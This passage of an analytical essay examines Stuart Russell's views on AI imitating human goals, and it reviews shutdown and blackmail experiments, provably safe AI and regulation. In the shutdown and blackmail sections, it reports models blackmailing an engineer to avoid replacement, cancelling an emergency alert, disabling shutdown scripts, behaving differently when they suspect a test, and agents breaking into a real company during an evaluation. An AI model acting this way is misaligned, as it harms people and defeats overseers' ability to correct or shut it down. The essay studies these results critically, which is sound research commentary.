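Whether this is dangerous depends on what kind of goal the machine picks up. The original CIRL paper noted that a robot shouldn't want coffee for itself just because its owner does. In another talk, *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023), Russell extended the point to imitation in general. He calls a goal "common" if everyone is satisfied whoever achieves it, and "indexical" if it matters who does.

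| A person's goal | A machine that copies the goal | A machine that helps with the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Slow climate change | Works to slow climate change | Works to slow climate change |
| Drink coffee | Tries to get coffee | Makes the person coffee |
| Stay alive | Tries to keep itself running | Protects the person |
| Gain power | Tries to gain power | Helps the person gain power |

Copying and helping have the same result only in the first row. The last row also shows why Russell isn't satisfied with a machine that helps whoever is using it. In ERR's Estonian interview *TI pioneer*, he argues for machines that are never completely certain of their objective and that serve the interests of humanity as a whole.

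Russell allowed in 2023 that imitation could align a machine by accident if the machine learned only common goals, but he thought this unlikely because people have so many indexical ones. But human writing also records nurses, translators and parents pursuing goals on behalf of others, and a model can imitate them too. Companies use post-training to make the model behave like this kind of helper. Russell's argument is a good reason to expect that a language model can act like a self-interested person, but a weaker reason to expect that it usually will.

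In the ERR interview, Russell attributes another fault, chatbots' sycophancy, to post-training, in which reinforcement learning trains them to please users. His remedy is again to make the machine uncertain about its objective. That would do much less about goals copied from people, because a machine that wanted to survive for its own sake would still want to even if it was unsure what people want.

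### How much of a language model is imitation

"Imitation humans", Russell's phrase for language models, fits a pretrained network better than a finished product. A paper he co-wrote describes all the leading models as reinforcement learning agents that their developers hold close to a predictor of text. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, call the usual restraint KL regularization. In its standard form, the model maximizes

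average reward − β × D,

where D measures how far its probabilities have moved from the predictor's, and β sets the price of moving. The solution is to multiply the predictor's probability for each reply by e^(reward/β) and rescale so that the total is 1.

Suppose a predictor of human writing gives an honest reply 99% of the time and a flattering one 1% of the time, and raters score flattery one point higher. With β at 1, the trained model flatters 2.7% of the time. With β at 0.1, it flatters 99.6% of the time. Reinforcement can thus make a model nearly always do something people rarely do. Cohen and colleagues argue that penalizing departures from the predictor does not reliably restrain very capable agents. A predictor has to assign some probability to actions it has never seen, so an agent can take those actions and incur only a small penalty.

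The main argument against Russell on imitation assumes that models are trained only to imitate people. Two of his co-authors, Cohen and Hutter, made this argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. A machine that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person, so training an imitator to be indistinguishable from people pushes it away from that outcome.

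Cohen and Hutter also answer several arguments for how an imitator could go wrong. One is that the machine must contain a planner to imitate people who plan, and that this planner will select seizing control as the best way to get anything done. They reply that computing a plan differs from carrying it out. An imitator might work out what emails a person would send to get computers manufactured, but no computers will be made unless something sends the emails. Another argument is that the machine will learn "achieve this goal" rather than "achieve this goal as a person would", because the first is simpler to learn. They answer that a network clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human plans from optimal ones, since it has been trained on so many human plans.

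The narrow conclusion is plausible, and history so far supports it. But nobody has ever had the powers that a very capable machine might have, so history doesn't show what people would do with them. The conclusion also covers only extinction. An imitator could still commit fraud or blackmail, as people do, and thousands of copies could do so at once.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go further and think language models took AI down a safer road. Their paper *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* discusses agents that call a language model repeatedly and store their goals and plans in ordinary language. People can read those goals and predict the agent's behavior much as they predict one another's. The benefit depends on the written goals actually guiding the agent, and on people noticing when they don't.

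### Shutdown and blackmail tests

Russell's main evidence that language models copy human goals is that they resist being switched off. In early 2026 he told Sinha, in *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct*, that in laboratory tests a system had chosen to kill a human rather than switch itself off. In November he described systems that searched the email of the engineer responsible for shutting them down, found evidence of misconduct and blackmailed him.

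The blackmail story closely matches a test in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. The model, acting as an assistant at a fictional company, read emails saying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. It threatened to expose him in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. But Anthropic had deliberately left it only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. When given more options, it tended to plead with decision-makers instead.

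In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues ran similar tests on 16 models from several companies. In the most extreme test, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room and running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models canceled it in at least some runs. The researchers called the setup extremely contrived.

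Skeptics suspect that the models were playing a part, because the scenario's secret affair, deadline and threatened machine resemble a thriller plot, and language models are trained on many stories about computers that refuse to be turned off. Lynch and colleagues have some evidence against this. When they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If the model were only acting out a story, recognizing the story should not have made blackmail so much less frequent. However, the model's stated view of its situation may not determine its behavior, and the researchers did not control which conclusion it reached.

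Whether the sender of a blackmail email was playing a part makes little difference to the victim, but it matters a great deal for predicting how often such emails will be sent, because behavior that depends on dramatic cues should be rare in ordinary office work.

Shutdown tests with more mundane tasks point to another explanation. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave models mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown script. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models were probably just trying to finish the work. When they told the models plainly that shutdown took priority over the task, the models stopped resisting. Palisade then tested more models with clearer instructions and found that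 some still resisted, though how often varied a lot with the wording.

Russell told NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* in November 2026 that people know "by observation, and to some extent measurement" that these systems have a very strong self-preservation instinct. The tests show that models will sometimes go to great lengths to avoid shutdown, but they don't establish that an instinct learned from people is the reason. A model could disable a shutdown script just to finish its math problems. Russell's older argument, that a machine can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, predicts this behavior whenever a task is unfinished. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving a model a task that would be completed by switching the model off. A model pursuing only the task would accept shutdown, while one with a survival instinct would resist.

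Recent incidents support his broader worry better than this particular explanation. In September he told NDTV that OpenAI had lost control of AI systems that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stole information. The attack took place during a cybersecurity evaluation in July, but the target was real. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. This behavior is close to what Russell's diagnosis of fixed objectives predicts, and explaining it requires neither role-play nor fear of death. When OpenAI later scrapped its planned GPT-6.1 Astra model after tests showed it to be deceptive, he said, "I think it's about time," according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

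### From alignment to proof

Russell now regrets the word "alignment", which he says he first used in this sense in 2014. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a second-hand account of the same interview, reports that he regrets it because people take it to mean a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. He made much the same complaint in 2023, when he said people imagine aligning the machine once and then letting it go.

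He similarly objects to the phrase "making AI safe", because it implies that somebody else supplies the system and safety researchers fix it afterwards. In the 2024 talk he compared this to being asked to make the contents of an alien spaceship safe. He would rather engineers built systems from parts they understand, combined in ways they can analyze, as they do with aircraft and nuclear power stations.

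CHAI had begun this work by October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, when it held its workshop on provably safe and beneficial AI. A sister workshop, held online, covered ethical principles and governance. Russell described the two as complementary, since the sister workshop dealt with what AI systems ought to do and the first with how to build systems that could be shown to do it.

Russell and many co-authors set out the approach more fully in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). Joseph Halpern, one of CHAI's founding investigators, and Tan Zhi-Xuan were also among them. A guarantee in their sense has three parts:

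- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check.

Under this approach, an untrusted neural network could propose a plan, and the verifier could reject it unless it came with a proof that it met the specification, so no one has to prove things about every weight in the network.

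Russell's "formal oracle", the most restricted version of this idea, only chooses the next valid step in a mathematical proof. It can't lie about the result, because each step either follows from the previous ones or doesn't. He suggested that such systems could still be very valuable, and so offer an alternative if people ever had to choose between shutting AI down and losing control of it.

### What a proof would have to cover

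Russell acknowledges that "safe" is too vague to prove, so he proposes starting with a few red lines. An AI system should not copy itself without permission, break into other computers or advise terrorists on biological weapons. Developers would have to show before release that their systems won't do these things. He would also have computer chips run only software that has a valid proof, using a technique from the 1990s called proof-carrying code.

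Proving that a system respects a red line would be much harder for some red lines than for others. Engineers already prove things like whether a program can open a network connection, which depends on the program and the machine it runs on. But whether a paragraph about chemistry helps someone make a weapon depends on what it means, what the reader already knows and what the reader does next, and nobody has a mathematical description of those things that would support a proof.

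Andrew Dickson pressed this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof applies to a model of the world, and he doubts that anyone can build one accurate enough for threats that involve biology or human behavior, or collect the data it would need. A simple bound shows why this matters. If the proof limits the chance of disaster to ε when the world model is right, and the world model has a chance δ of being wrong in some way that matters, then

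chance of disaster ≤ ε + δ.

Russell asked Sinha whether people should tolerate a one in a million chance of extinction, or one in a trillion. Suppose a verifier achieves the one in a million bound, but there is a 1% chance that the world model is seriously wrong. The overall bound is then just over 1%, and lowering it much would require a better world model, not a better proof.

Defenders can answer that engineers manage the same problem with bridges and aircraft by using conservative models and monitoring what happens. They can add that limiting what the AI system is allowed to do reduces how much of the world the model needs to describe. These are good replies for a controller in a power station, but they help much less with a general assistant that talks to millions of people about anything they like, which is what companies are selling.

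### Safety requirements before release

When companies object that they could not comply with a law requiring strong evidence of safety, Russell answers that the problem comes from the technology they chose, and that the public should not have to accept the risk because of it. According to Lrytas' *Ekspertas* (2026), at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 he accused governments of neglecting their duty by letting private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on Earth. He also said that the heads of the main AI companies would like to disarm but can't do so alone, because their investors would fire them.

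In 2024 Russell complained that safety researchers had no worldwide body to speak and lobby for them. He later founded the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. He had also called for a research institute with global funding, and for companies that would build provably safe AI on the scale of today's largest developers.

When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that the industry pace its progress, Russell compared slowing down to driving toward a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted "a barrier across the track" that a developer could pass only by showing that its system was safe. He told NDTV that Amodei was really asking for such a barrier in his essay and was right to, although InternetUA presents Russell's remarks as criticism of Anthropic. Russell has also argued, in Hindustan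 Times' *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct*, that the barrier would let slower companies catch up with the leaders.

Russell usually compares AI to aircraft and medicines, which must meet a standard lower than proof. Regulators approve drugs based on clinical trials, sometimes without knowing exactly how a drug works. A government could similarly require extensive testing of language models without waiting for a theory of how they work. But the blackmail results suggest that a language model, unlike a drug, might behave differently when it is being tested, so a regulator could not take good test results at face value.

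### The expert-systems comparison

In the ERR interview, Russell compared the dominance of language models to the boom in expert systems in the mid-1980s. An expert system applied rules that programmers had collected from specialists, such as doctors or engineers, and companies invested heavily in these systems before their limits became clear. Researchers kept working on neural networks during the boom. If they had given up because expert systems were popular, Russell said, there would be no large language models today. He thinks universities exist partly to pursue less popular approaches, since their researchers don't have to get the next product to market.

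He also suggested that an older technology might be the right one. Training a neural network, he argued, is essentially training a circuit. People stopped wiring circuits for each calculation once they had general-purpose computers and could write programs, which are far more powerful. However, a small change usually breaks a program, so a machine can't improve a program gradually, as it can a network. A programming language without this weakness might change that, but he said the field had found something that more or less works and was rushing ahead with it.

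As a forecast that language models will stall, the comparison looked weak within a year. In February 2026, in Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*, Russell rejected the idea that larger models and more computing power would produce real intelligence, and predicted that the investment bubble would burst without further breakthroughs. In November, Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive* reported him as saying that artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at everything, was one to four years away. His view may have changed less than this suggests. In Hindustan Times' account of the same event, he attributed estimates of 2027 to 2030 to company leaders and added that, as an outsider, he didn't know where the leading edge was.

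His remarks about mathematics are less open to doubt. He told the audience that one OpenAI system had solved 400 of the 4,000 most important problems in a few days. In his newsletter *AI #189*, Mowshowitz instead counts 90 of the top 500 open problems, along with many others, at an average of three hours of computing per question. OpenAI cautioned that results without a machine-checked proof could contain errors. In November, *AI #196* (2026) reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic later used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

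Expert systems never did anything comparable. They stalled because specialists had to supply the knowledge for each new subject by hand, whereas nobody supplied the proofs of these theorems. Mathematics is a favorable case because a computer can check the answer, so success there is weaker evidence about work without clear right answers. Russell can also point out that the 2026 models rely on much more than scaling up text prediction. In the ERR interview he listed post-training and the ability to reason before answering as the main things missing from the 2020 edition of his textbook. But if each such addition counts as a breakthrough, it is hard to say what evidence would show that language models were the right approach.

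These results also complicate Russell's hopes for proof. A language model that writes Lean does much of what he wanted from a formal oracle, because people can trust the theorem without trusting the model. Making proofs easier to produce could make verifiers more practical, but it would not supply the missing world models, and the systems that write the proofs can also do many other things.

The comparison works better as advice about where to keep unpopular research alive. Even then, Russell's version simplifies the history, since company laboratories did some of the important work on neural networks, including Yann LeCun's at Bell Labs. Neural networks also needed decades of faster computers and larger datasets before they succeeded, and many other ideas that survived in universities never returned. Assistance games could eventually succeed or remain on the margins. But while an expert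 system that stopped improving mostly disappointed its investors, a capable language model makes Russell's safety argument more urgent.
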